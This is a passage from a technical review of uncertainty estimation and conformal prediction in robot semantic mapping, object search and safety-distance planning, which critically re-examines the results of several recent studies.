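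Changes between video frames can also help reveal mistakes. KIT's *MED DIGEST* (2026) summarises a study of surgical images in which ordinary uncertainty monitors missed errors that the network made with high confidence. The researchers built a monitor that also checks whether the segmented shape is plausible and stays consistent over time, but it still raised false alarms on moderately degraded images. A robot could make similar checks, for example by raising an alarm when a person disappears from the segmentation in the middle of an open road. But if the network has never detected an object, there is no earlier shape to compare.

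A second sensor, such as lidar or a depth camera, doesn't depend on the camera network's label list, so it can register a solid object that the network has labelled "road". Chan and colleagues tried their camera methods on a dataset of small road obstacles recorded with both a camera and lidar, under deliberately difficult conditions such as low light, and all of the methods did poorly. Lidar supplies its own light, and a pattern designed to fool the camera network need not affect lidar. The protection is lost if the planner lets a confident "road" label overrule the lidar.

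## Does uncertainty help a robot decide that it has found an object?

A depth camera can show that something solid is ahead, but not that it is the bed a robot is looking for. The robot has to rely on its labels to identify the bed, and the search fails if it stops at a sofa instead. Prasanna and colleagues tested whether uncertainty helps with this decision in the simulated home search described earlier. They measured whether whole searches succeed, so their results include the effects of one mistake leading to another.

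### The search task

The task comes from a 2023 competition in Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through scans of real homes. Each episode puts the robot in a home it has never seen and names a kind of object to find. The robot succeeds if it declares the object found from a spot that is within 1 metre of the object and has a view of it. It fails if it makes the declaration anywhere else, which ends the episode, or if it makes no declaration within 1,000 steps.

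Researchers usually train the navigation software for this task on perfect labels from the simulator and use a segmentation network only in the final test, so the software never learns to handle wrong labels. Prasanna and colleagues collected ten earlier comparisons between perfect labels and a network's labels. On average, the success rate was 25.8 percentage points lower with the network's labels, and the gap ranged from 10 to 52 points. The comparisons used different homes and target objects, so the average is only a rough guide.

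For their own tests, they used three networks that other teams had trained on other images. Mask R-CNN was the most common choice in earlier work, Segformer is a newer design, and EMSANet uses depth as well as colour. They applied temperature scaling to Segformer and EMSANet, using labelled images of the scanned homes. EMSANet's expected calibration error fell from 26 points to 5, but Segformer's fell by only one point. They could not use their full method with Mask R-CNN because it doesn't give label probabilities for every pixel.

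### Averaging many views of one spot

In their method, each map cell stores a probability for every label, averaged over all the views of that cell. The average gives more weight to views with low uncertainty. If u is the normalised entropy of the pixel in one view, that view has a weight of 1/u:

cell probabilities = (sum of each view's probabilities × 1/u) / (sum of 1/u)

The system then takes the normalised entropy of the averaged probabilities as the cell's map uncertainty. The robot declares the target found only if it is within 1 metre of the target's cell and that cell's map uncertainty is below 0.4.

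The paper's formula for u is missing the minus sign in front of the sum, so as printed it gives values between −1 and 0. This must be a misprint, because the paper also states that u lies between 0 and 1. The missing sign would not change the weighted average, since the minus signs cancel, but with negative uncertainties nearly every cell would pass the 0.4 test.

Suppose the only labels are "bed" and "other", and the robot has seen one cell twice:

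| | Probability of "bed" | Uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.90 | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| Second view | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.83 | |

The average is (0.90 × 2.13 + 0.40 × 1.03) / (2.13 + 1.03), or 0.74. Its uncertainty is 0.83, about twice the limit, so the robot keeps searching. If the robot had used only the first view and accepted the most probable label, it would have declared that it had found a bed.

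With two labels, the average has to reach about 0.92 to pass. A robot that saw "bed" at 0.90 in a hundred views would never declare it found, because the average can't exceed 0.90. More views help only if some of them give a higher score.

The same limit is much looser with a longer list of labels, because normalising divides the entropy by a larger maximum. With 20 labels, a cell that is 51% "bed" and 49% "sofa" has a normalised entropy of 0.23 and would pass. Engineers would therefore have to choose a new limit whenever the list changes, and even then a near tie between the target and its most likely lookalike might still pass.

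Weighting by 1/u also gives very confident views a lot of influence. In the two-label case, one view at 0.999 counts as much as 85 views at 0.40, so a single overconfident mistake could determine the cell's label. Temperature scaling limits this. A temperature of 2 changes those probabilities to 0.97 and 0.45, so the confident view counts only five times as much as a doubtful one.

### What happened in the simulated homes

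Prasanna and colleagues first sent the robot along the shortest path to the target, so that every method received the same images. Then they let a learned policy choose the route, so wrong labels could lead the robot to the wrong room. The policy was a neural network trained by trial and error with perfect labels.

They compared their method with several simpler ones. "Latest label" overwrites the cell's label with each new view. "Counting" divides the number of times a cell received the target's label by the number of close views of that cell, and counts the object as found if both the ratio and the number of views are high enough. "Latest label, filtered" works like "latest label" but ignores any new label whose uncertainty is too high. "Multiplying" combines the probabilities from successive views by Bayes' rule, as if each view were independent evidence.

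These are the results with EMSANet, as percentages of episodes. A false find means the robot declared success at the wrong object, and a missed find means it never declared success.

| Method | Fixed path: success | False finds | Missed finds | Learned policy: success | False finds | Missed finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 75.0 | 3.8 | 21.2 |
| Latest label | 30.1 | 67.0 | 3.0 | 15.8 | 81.8 | 2.4 |
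| Counting | 69.2 | 12.4 | 18.4 | 48.3 | 20.9 | 30.8 |
| Latest label, filtered | 71.7 | 7.9 | 20.4 | 51.2 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Multiplying | 70.3 | 19.1 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Averaging, no uncertainty limit | 44.7 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 10.3 |
| Averaging, no temperature scaling | 47.9 | 48.2 | 3.9 | 32.2 | 54.5 | 13.3 |
| Averaging with both | 73.8 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 55.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 |
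| Weighted averaging with both | 74.9 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 56.4 | 15.6 | 28.0 |

A robot that relied on the latest label stopped at the wrong object in most episodes. The full method cut false finds from 67.0% to 8.7% on the fixed paths and from 81.8% to 15.6% with the learned policy. It still fell short of perfect labels by 24.3 points on the fixed paths and 18.6 points with the learned policy.

With averaging, the success rate on the fixed paths was 73.8% when both the uncertainty limit and temperature scaling were used, but below 50% when either was missing. Without temperature scaling, EMSANet's probabilities are probably so close to 1 that the uncertainty limit seldom blocks a declaration.

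### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

Counting, which uses no uncertainty estimate, gained 39.1 points over the latest label on fixed paths and 32.5 with the learned policy. The full method gained 44.8 and 40.6 points, which is 5.7 and 8.1 more than counting. Combining observations over time therefore provides most of the improvement.

The filtered latest label also did slightly better than counting, although it involves no averaging. Averaging without an uncertainty limit did far worse than either. The successful methods all reject weak evidence, and an uncertainty threshold is one way to do that.

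Giving confident views more weight made little difference with EMSANet, raising success by 1.1 points on the fixed paths and 0.8 with the learned policy. Six episodes, or 0.8% of the test, failed even with perfect labels, and these had missing or incorrect targets. That implies roughly 750 episodes in total, so 1.1 points is about eight episodes. With Segformer on fixed paths, the weighting raised success from 65.8% to 70.4%, but it did so by making the robot less strict. Missed finds fell from 27.7% to 15.8%, while false finds rose from 6.5% to 13.8%. A team that considers a false find much worse than a missed one might prefer the plain average.

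With EMSANet, missed finds rose from 3.0% with the latest label to 16.4% with the full method on fixed paths, and from 2.4% to 28.0% with the learned policy. Part of the rise is due to counting, since an episode that ends at the wrong object can't become a missed find. The learned policy also missed 21.2% of targets with perfect labels, which could account for most of its 28.0%. But on the fixed paths the robot always reached the target, so the 16.4% missed there resulted from the method's caution.

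The uncertainty limit also doesn't remove false targets from the map. On fixed paths, the full method's map averaged 4.58 false targets per episode, compared with 0.52 for counting, which erases a target after enough close views fail to confirm it. The learned policy could still walk to each false target. Prasanna and colleagues suggest giving the policy the uncertainty map as an input so it can learn to inspect doubtful areas more closely, but they left this for future work.

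With Segformer and the learned policy, the full method did slightly worse than an older method called Skill Fusion, succeeding in 52.9% of episodes compared with 54.3%. Skill Fusion raises a cell's score whenever the cell is labeled as the target and lets the score decay when it isn't. Its developers designed it for Segformer, and Segformer was still poorly calibrated after temperature scaling, which Prasanna and colleagues offer as the explanation. On fixed paths, the full method did better, with 70.4% compared with 66.0% for Skill Fusion.

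The way a robot combines its views can change which network performs best. When the robot used the latest label and followed fixed paths, Mask R-CNN succeeded in 46.1% of episodes and EMSANet in 30.1%. With the best method for each network, Mask R-CNN reached 59.2% and EMSANet 74.9%.

All of these figures measure task success. A false find means the robot stopped beside the wrong piece of furniture, and a missed find means it kept moving. The study doesn't report collisions or how close the robot came to anything, so it can't show that uncertainty made the robot physically safer. In *WildOS* (2026), a system for finding objects outdoors, labels influence only where the robot searches, while a map of the terrain's shape determines where it can safely drive. If that map is right, a wrong label wastes time but doesn't send the robot over a ledge.

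### Weaker gains from a stronger starting point

An earlier study, *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), found much less benefit from a better-calibrated map. It examined what happens when a robot multiplies probabilities from many views. If a network gives a spot a 51% chance of being a sofa in each of 50 nearby views, the combined probability is 88%. Multiplying counts each view as independent evidence, even though the views may all repeat the same small bias.

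Temperature scaling on the images barely improved the map's calibration. With Segformer, it lowered the pixels' calibration error from 12.4 to 11.4 points, on a measure that weights classes equally, but the map's error only fell from 45.1 to 45.0. When Marques and colleagues chose the temperature to suit the map instead, the map's error fell to 17.6 points and the pixels' rose to 54.6. Prasanna and colleagues report calibration only for images, so their map uncertainties may not match real error rates. Their rule can still work because they chose the 0.4 limit by trial on training episodes, but that limit may not suit other homes.

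Marques and colleagues then put their maps into an existing object-search system and ran 500 episodes. The system succeeded in 60.4% of episodes with averaging and 59.6% in its original form. That is a difference of four episodes, well within the standard error of about 2.2 points. With perfect labels, success rose to 72.4%, so there was room to improve. The original system already ignored labels below a tuned confidence threshold, and its network had been trained on images from the same collection of homes, so it probably made fewer false finds to begin with than a robot that accepts every new label.

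Tuning a detector's confidence threshold can substantially improve object search without any map of uncertainty. In *OVSegDT* (2025), where a robot searched for objects from a much wider range of categories, tuning raised success from 28.8% to 35.7% and cut the segmentation's false positive rate from 11.9% to 5.5%. The rate of missed objects stayed at about 68%. Misses were the larger problem in this system, and rejecting doubtful detections can't recover an object that the network never detected.

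Better labels help too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, replaced a standard Mask R-CNN with a version trained further on Gibson, the set of scanned buildings also used in their test. Success rose from 71.2% to 79.9% with one simple search policy and by at least six percentage points with another. Adding uncertainty to counting produced about the same gain in the Prasanna study. Wang and colleagues also found that, with the second policy, newer detectors without the extra training did no better than the standard Mask R-CNN. People steering the robot with the same camera views succeeded in 98% of episodes.

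*PSG-Nav* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracks uncertainty about whole objects instead of map cells. Each view of an object adds one vote for the detector's top label, so an object labelled a table seven times and a desk three times is given a 70% chance of being a table. The system counts votes because detectors that can look for any named object often have poorly calibrated confidences. It uses these percentages to produce three possible versions of the home, and a language model compares the places to search in each one.

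This system succeeded in 66.1% of episodes, compared with 58.4% when it gave every object a single fixed label. Most of that gain depended on grouping nearby objects. When Chen and colleagues kept the label probabilities but removed the grouping, success fell to 58.8%. The groups let the language model reject unlikely combinations, such as a toilet in a living room. Uncertain labels seem to have been useful mainly because the language model could use context to choose between them.

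### Going closer to check

A robot that doubts a detection can also collect better evidence. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. It argues that low confidence is a poor guide to when a robot needs another look, because a network can be confident about a distant or half-hidden object. Raising the confidence threshold can then remove real targets before it removes mistakes.

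They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each possible target. During training, the correct answer was "uncertain" if the object covered less than 2% of the image, filled less than 40% of the box drawn around it or was more than 3 metres away on average. A robot can often improve all three by moving. The system keeps up to four dissimilar views and combines the answers for them. If the result is still "uncertain", the system steers the robot towards the object. Within 1 metre, the model must answer "yes" or "no".

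Wu and colleagues added this check to a search system called VLFM and compared it with simpler checks:

| Stopping rule | Success | False finds | Wrongly rejected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own rule | 63.6% | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Yes or no only | 64.4% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, no special approach | 65.3% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, robot approaches | 66.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

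Letting the system answer "uncertain" meant the robot wrongly reported finding its target less often but abandoned more real targets, a trade-off much like the one in the Prasanna study. Sending the robot closer reduced both errors. The robot had to move because turning on the spot settled only 32.4% of the doubtful cases correctly, while the full approach settled 83.6% and added an average of 1.69 metres to the path.

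The two kinds of wrong decision fell by 17.5 points in total, but success rose by only 2.5. Many of the searches that avoided a wrong decision failed later for another reason. All other failures, which include running out of time, never detecting the target and collisions, rose from 3.2% to 18.2%. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the extra failures were collisions. But fewer false finds need not mean a safer robot, because a search that doesn't stop at the wrong object goes on for longer and gives the robot more chances to hit something.

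Across eight search systems and three sets of homes, the check raised success by 3.6 points on average. ApexNav, which already combined several views of each possible target, gained the least, between 0.7 and 1.8 points. This fits the weak result in the study by Marques and colleagues, because another check can add less when a system already handles doubtful detections well.

Wu and colleagues also tested a fixed confidence threshold on unfamiliar images. They set the threshold using one collection of homes, where it correctly withheld judgement on 81.4% of the views that were too poor to decide. On another collection it did so on only 63.7%, and the share of wrong objects it accepted rose from 12.6% to 17.9%. For the model trained to answer "uncertain", that share rose from 7.5% to 8.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because its training labels came from the same rule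 that defined a poor view in the test. Still, the result suggests that Prasanna and colleagues' 0.4 limit may be less reliable on other collections, because they chose and tested it on homes from a single one.

The extra check didn't catch every mistake. The robot still accepted 35.4% of the sofas that the detector had mistaken for beds, down from 79.2% with the detector alone. *WildOS* identifies the same weakness, noting that when a network misclassifies an object from many viewpoints, collecting more views doesn't correct the mistake.

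Results from other recent systems support checking the target before stopping. *ReMemNav* (2026) removed its three main components one at a time and found that checking the target contributed most to success. *Have You Seen It Clearly?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that responds differently to two kinds of uncertainty. If it hasn't seen a place well, it moves to a better viewpoint. If it has a good view but the evidence about the object conflicts, it stays put and uses a language model to compare the current and earlier images. The system found the target in 69.2% of episodes, but it also changed how the robot decides to revisit places, so we can't tell from that figure how much using uncertainty helped.

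Designers also have to decide what the robot does if it remains uncertain. Prasanna and colleagues' rule treats the object as not found. In *DRIVE-Nav* (2026), the model examines up to three views as the robot approaches, and the robot accepts the object unless the model has definitely rejected it by then. Accepting by default produces more false finds but fewer missed objects. The better default depends on what the robot does next. Waiting beside the wrong chair does little harm, but a robot that picks up or throws away the wrong object may do damage that another minute of searching would have avoided.

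Checking the label doesn't help if the map prevents the robot from reaching the object. In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced VLFM's depth sensor with depth estimated from colour images. The estimates were off by about 10% on average, but success fell from 68.2% to 10.8%, mostly because false obstacles blocked passages and the robot gave up exploring. Their system reached 70.1% with estimated depth. It lets two later views of free space clear an obstacle, however many earlier views supported it, and it stops at a target only if views from different positions agree. Prasanna and colleagues' results don't include this source of failure, because their robot used measured depth.

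## Can an uncertain map still guarantee a safe distance?

Prasanna and colleagues gave no estimate of how often their uncertainty limit of 0.4 would mislead a robot in a new home. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set such a limit with a mathematical guarantee. It gives each pixel or map cell a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 90%. The robot can then keep the distance required by the most dangerous label on the list, even if another label is more likely.

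### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, in which engineers set aside some labelled examples that the network didn't train on and use them only for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps:

- Give each calibration example a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. A bad mistake has a score near 1.
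- Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
- Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the score quantile, q.
- For a new example, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q in the prediction set.

With 50 examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so q is the 46th lowest score.

The new example also has a score, but nobody can calculate it without the true label. If the example comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when all the scores are sorted. It has a 46/51 (90.2%) chance of being among the first 46, and whenever it is, the true label is in the set.

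This argument holds even if the softmax probabilities are inaccurate. An overconfident network has some very high calibration scores, which raise q and let less probable labels into the set. A bad network therefore produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise in place of the scores would give valid sets, but each would be a large random selection of labels and therefore useless.

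Suppose that a robot has to stay 4 metres from people and half a metre from trees, and that a map cell has probabilities of 0.70 for "tree", 0.22 for "person" and 0.08 for "free space". A robot that uses the likeliest label keeps half a metre away. With conformal prediction, the distance depends on q:

| Score quantile q | Lowest probability allowed | Prediction set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
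| 0.75 | 0.25 | Tree | 0.5 m |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Tree, person | 4 m |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Tree, person, free space | 4 m |

A q of 0.80 is just high enough to include "person" in the set, so the robot keeps 4 metres away. Raising q further adds "free space" but doesn't change the distance, since free space requires none.

### What the promise leaves out

The proof relies on exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the scores are reordered. In practice, this means the new example must not differ systematically from the calibration examples. Calibrating at midday and then driving at dusk breaks this assumption, as does calibrating on 50 successive video frames of one street and then turning onto another.

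The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over all cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee doesn't carry over to subgroups. If 20 of 1,000 map cells contain a person and the prediction sets omit "person" from all 20, coverage can still be 98%. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each true label, but they then need enough examples of people.

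Stricter guarantees need more data. For an error rate of 1% with 50 examples, the formula gives 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to the 51st lowest score. There are only 50 scores, so the only valid set contains every label. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

### Covered pixels and safe paths

Suppose a robot's path depends on the labels of 200 map cells, and each prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. On average, 20 of the sets will be wrong. The chance that all 200 are right would be less than one in a billion if the errors were independent, and 90% if they always occurred together. Real errors fall somewhere in between, and the per-cell guarantee doesn't determine where. To guarantee 90% for the whole path however the errors are related, an engineer would have to limit each cell's error rate to 0.1/200, or 0.05%.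 That takes at least 1,999 calibration examples and would probably produce very large sets.

Some methods give a guarantee about a whole image instead. Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, build sets intended to contain the entire correct segmentation at a chosen rate. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks a predicted region so that the false positives left inside it amount to no more than 5% of the original prediction in, for example, at least 90% of images. This limit may still be too loose for a robot. If the original prediction is a road of 100,000 pixels, the limit allows 5,000 false-positive pixels, enough to cover five distant people of 1,000 pixels each.

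For each predicted label, the filter by Badjie and colleagues finds the highest uncertainty threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of the accepted calibration pixels are wrong, then rejects each pixel whose uncertainty is above it. They tested the filter on images from bicycle-mounted cameras in Lisbon, with three labels (path, obstacle and background). At the 5% setting, the reported error rate among accepted "path" pixels was 1.4% with the DINOv2 network but 44% with SegFormer. Among accepted "obstacle" pixels, it was 37% with DINOv2 and 90% with Mask2Former.

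These error rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Its precision figures imply that only about 7% of the pixels SegFormer labelled "path" were wrong before any filtering, and the filter accepted nearly all path pixels. One of the tables may contain a mistake. The method also has a weakness, because its rule for choosing a threshold lacks the small-sample correction of split conformal prediction. Badjie and colleagues recommend checking the error rate for each label and each new setting.

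The definition of "coverage" also needs checking, because it may not require correct labels. In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Test-Time Uncertainty in Robotic Vision*, Liu and Mohanty report 89.8% coverage on street images against a target of 90%. But they count a pixel as covered if its entropy is below the threshold, whether or not its label is correct, so pixels showing a person would count as covered even if the model confidently labelled them "road".

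### Calibrating on whole environments

A robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. Suppose engineers calibrate its perception along its normal routes. The calibrated margins are wider, so the robot takes different routes and sees obstacles from angles missing from the calibration data.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, solve this by treating a whole environment as a single example and scoring it by its worst error. Their network draws boxes around obstacles. The score for a room is the amount by which the boxes would have to grow to enclose every obstacle, as seen from every position in the room. They take the quantile of these scores over several hundred rooms and enlarge all boxes by that amount in use. Because the score already includes the worst position, it doesn't matter which route the robot takes. (They can't check every position, so they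 use a fixed sample.)

In 100 simulated rooms with chairs, this method kept the rate of missed obstacles below the chosen limit. A version calibrated on errors averaged over positions exceeded the limit at every setting tested.

The enlarged boxes can block a lot of floor at first, but the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. If the boxes from every viewpoint enclose the real obstacles, so does the area where those boxes overlap, and the robot can treat everything outside that area as free.

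Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, apply the same idea to labels. Their robot has to reach a goal while keeping a semantic safety distance from each object, which is a clearance that depends on what the object is: 4 metres for a person, 2 for a truck, 1 for a car and 0.5 for a tree. The score of a calibration environment comes from the label probabilities in the robot's map:

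s = the highest value of (1 − probability of the true label)

over all the cells the robot observes, all moments and all paths. One badly mistaken cell at one moment therefore sets the score for the entire environment. In return, if a new environment's score is no higher than q, every prediction set in it contains the true label throughout the journey.

The planner assigns each cell whichever of its possible labels has the largest safety distance. It adds 1 metre to that distance, the width of a cell, because an object may fill the cell. Then it looks for a path to the goal. If there is none, the robot explores around cells that have more than one possible label until the planner finds a path.

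### Does it keep the robot at a distance?

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the planner on simulated sites 70 metres long and 25 metres wide. Each site had nine trees in fixed rows, a car, a truck and one person, usually near the trees. They calibrated on 50 sites, with ten random paths in each, and tested on 61 others. They also used a stricter form of the guarantee, designed to hold for at least 90% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For a 90% target, this raises q from the 46th lowest score to about the 48th.

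They compared the method with two others. One used each cell's likeliest label. The other took the map's probabilities at face value and added labels, starting with the most probable, until they summed to at least 90%. A mission counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal and never came too close to anything. These are the results at the 90% target:

| Planner | Successful missions | Sites where every set was right | Average path |
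|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 65.6% | 10.2% | 48.9 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 76.7% | 41.7% | 66.1 m |
| Conformal sets | 96.7% | 90.2% | 71.7 m |

The conformal planner succeeded in 59 of 61 missions, and the likeliest-label planner in 40. Most of the simpler planners' failures involved partly hidden objects. In a typical case, the map labelled a person among the trees as "tree", and the likeliest-label planner recognised the person only after the robot was already too close. The uncalibrated sets had the same problem because the map was overconfident. If the map gives "tree" a probability above 90%, that method stops adding labels and leaves out "person". A conformal threshold can include labels with very low probabilities if the calibration sites contained equally bad mistakes.

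Missions succeeded more often than the maps were right, since a mislabelled cell does no harm if the robot never goes near it or if the wrong and correct labels require the same distance. Paths planned with calibrated sets were 47% longer than those planned with the most likely label, but only 8% longer than those planned with uncalibrated sets. Calibrated sets also had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than uncalibrated ones, which is the clearest evidence here that calibration itself is useful. Setting the target at 95% raised the success rate to 98.4% and the average path length to 74.7 metres.

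The guarantee is narrower than the title's "safe planning" might imply, because it assumes that the robot knows its own position, that its sensor covers all directions and that any object within range returns a measurement. The map treats a cell without a measurement as free space, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an object the sensor misses completely. The simulated camera had only a 90-degree view, but Sundarsingh and colleagues saw no failures from this. The theory also requires the worst error over all possible paths, which ten calibration paths can miss. Mission success was 96.6% with one calibration path, 89.2% with five, 96.7% with ten and 100% with twenty.

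The guarantee also requires the objects to stay where they are. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 4 metres in less than three seconds, and the calibration doesn't account for that movement. Conformal prediction can't determine whether 4 metres is the right distance, so someone has to choose it.

To test what happens when exchangeability fails, Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the old calibration but changed the sites, varying the number of trees from one to ten, placing them at random, and setting the light to dawn or dusk. The share of sites where every set was right fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, well below the target. Mission success fell only from 96.7% to 93.4%, but the theory no longer guaranteed that result. The trees seemed to matter more than the light. A delivery robot that moves to another town would face a much larger change than rearranged trees.

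They also ran a real wheeled robot using the calibration from the simulator, but reported only the length of its path, which was 24.4 metres at a 90% target, 24.9 at 95% and 25.8 at 99%. The longer paths show that the robot became more cautious as the target rose, but not that it kept a safe distance. With 50 calibration sites, a 99% guarantee is possible only if every prediction set contains every label.

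### Recalibrating on the move

A fixed threshold has two weaknesses in an unfamiliar building. First, conditions change from room to room. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots in crowds, notes that standard split calibration isn't designed to follow errors that change over time, and updates its threshold while running. Second, new kinds of object appear, and adding a label to softmax changes all the other probabilities. If "tree" has a score of 2 and "person" a score of 1, the probability of "person" is 0.27. Adding "bush" with a score of 2 lowers it to 0.16. With a cut-off of 0.20, "person" then drops out of the set, even though the robot has no new evidence about whether a person is there.

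*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both. Its system, also called CoSMO, uses a vision-language model that turns pictures and words into lists of numbers, so that the list for a picture of a table is close to the list for the word "table". Each map cell stores the list for its part of the image. The prediction set contains every known label whose word is within a distance Q of the cell, and adding another word doesn't change the existing distances. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of labels from one to four, the coverage of a softmax method with a fixed threshold fell from 100% to zero, while CoSMO's stayed at about 90%.

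The robot starts with no labels at all. An "expert", which could be a larger model in a data centre or a person, later tells it what the objects near it were and how much distance each requires. The robot adds any new labels to its list and checks whether its current threshold would have covered all the true labels in that neighbourhood. It then adjusts a working error rate a:

new a = a + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

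Here "miss" is 1 if any nearby cell's true label was outside the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold Q is the (1 − a) quantile of past scores. If a starts at 10%, a miss lowers it to 5.5%, which raises Q and enlarges the sets, while a success raises a to 10.5% and makes the sets slightly smaller. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over time the method settles at one miss in ten.

This gives a guarantee that holds even if conditions change. If a starts at 10%, the share of misses after T checks differs from 10% by at most 19/T, which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 checks but 19 points after 100. But these checks concern places the robot has already passed. For its current location, the bound also includes terms for how fast conditions change during the delay and how strongly successive checks depend on each other. Nobody knows these values in advance.

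CoSMO's guarantee also differs in kind from that of Sundarsingh and colleagues, who guarantee that in 90% of sites no set is wrong at any point in the journey. CoSMO allows about 50 misses in a journey of 500 steps, and they could all occur in the same kitchen.

### Where the 61.6% comes from

Wang and colleagues ran 2,195 simulated episodes in scanned buildings, in which a robot had to find a series of objects. The episodes involved no people. Five kinds of furniture and fittings had a safety distance: 0.5 metres for tables, 0.4 for cabinets and chests of drawers, 0.3 for showers and 0.2 for televisions. Coming closer than this counted as a "semantic collision" and ended the episode, whether or not the robot touched anything.

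| Method | Semantic collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle shapes only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Likeliest label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, all labels known from the start | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CoSMO, with a detector as the expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Widest margin around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a 61.6% reduction in semantic collisions, from 25.5% to 9.8%, or 15.7 percentage points. Switching to the likeliest-label method, without conformal prediction, accounts for 12.4 of those points, or 79%. That switch also replaced the obstacle detector, so not all of the 12.4 points are due to the safety distances.

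Conformal calibration contributes the remaining 3.3 points, a quarter fewer semantic collisions than using the most likely label. That is about 72 fewer collisions, but also about 101 fewer successful searches. The loss of successful searches depends on how much room there is. In a fairly open building, collisions fell from 12.5% to 7.5% while success fell only from 14.5% to 14.0%. In a cramped one, collisions fell from 26.0% to 23.0% and success from 24.5% to 20.0%, presumably because the margins closed off doorways and corridors.

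Keeping half a metre from every detected obstacle, whatever it was, was the crudest method and the safest, with about 20 fewer collisions than CoSMO. The collisions that remained (8.9%) can't be due to wrong labels, because every detected obstacle already had the widest margin. They must have other causes, such as undetected obstacles. CoSMO's figure was 9.8%, so better labels could have made the robot only slightly safer in this test. CoSMO completed more searches than the uniform margin, 13.8% compared with 8.7%, with nearly the same number of collisions.

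A smaller test of 330 episodes raises doubts about whether the coverage target affects safety. CoSMO had semantic collisions in 9.1% of episodes with a target of 20%, 9.4% with 40%, 10.0% with 60%, 8.2% with 80%, and 10.3% with the usual 90%. Collisions occurred in four more episodes with the 90% target than with the 20% target. If the prediction sets were what kept the robot out of the safety zones, the 90% target should have resulted in clearly fewer collisions.

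The main results also depend on an expert that is always right, because the simulator supplied the true labels. In the full test, replacing this expert with an ordinary object detector raised collisions only from 9.8% to 10.5%. In the smaller test, with a target of 80%, collisions rose from 8.2% to 13.0%. Using the most likely label gave 12.4%, a difference of only two episodes, so the two methods seem to have done about equally well, although Wang and colleagues write that the one with the detector did better. Delays of up to 100 steps in the expert's answers did little harm, with collisions staying between 10.0% and 10.9%.

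### No label, no margin

Sometimes no known label is close enough to a cell, and the prediction set is empty. This happens when the robot meets a new kind of object before the expert has named it, or when a familiar object looks unusual. CoSMO then adds no safety distance and only avoids driving into the object. The robot therefore leaves less room around an object it can't identify than around one it recognises as a table, although the cautious choice would be to leave more.

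Wang and colleagues tested wider margins for empty sets, with the expert's answer arriving either immediately or after 50 steps:

| Margin for an empty set | Collisions, no delay | Collisions, 50 steps' delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.2 m | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 m | 10.9% | 11.8% |

The wider margins didn't help, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit. In each of the six settings, at most two collisions happened before the robot had learned the relevant label. The robot had only five hazards to learn, all common, and the expert named them correctly at every step. In a real building, a robot could meet an object that neither it nor its expert recognises.

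The wider margins also did little to hinder the robot. With no delay, it got stuck in 42.7% of episodes without a margin and 43.6% with the widest, and it succeeded in 12.7% and 13.0%. Wang and colleagues show that giving cells with empty sets the largest safety distance of any category, known or unknown, would extend their guarantee to those cells. They used no margin in the main experiments to isolate the effect of the calibrated sets, which makes sense in an experiment, but the widest margin is the better default near people.

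Even then, an unknown object that resembles a known one would not have an empty set. A robot that has never learned "child" might put only "doll" in the set and keep the distance for a doll. The guarantee explicitly excludes such cases. This is the same problem as a confident label on an unknown object, and conformal prediction doesn't solve it, because a set can only contain labels on the list.

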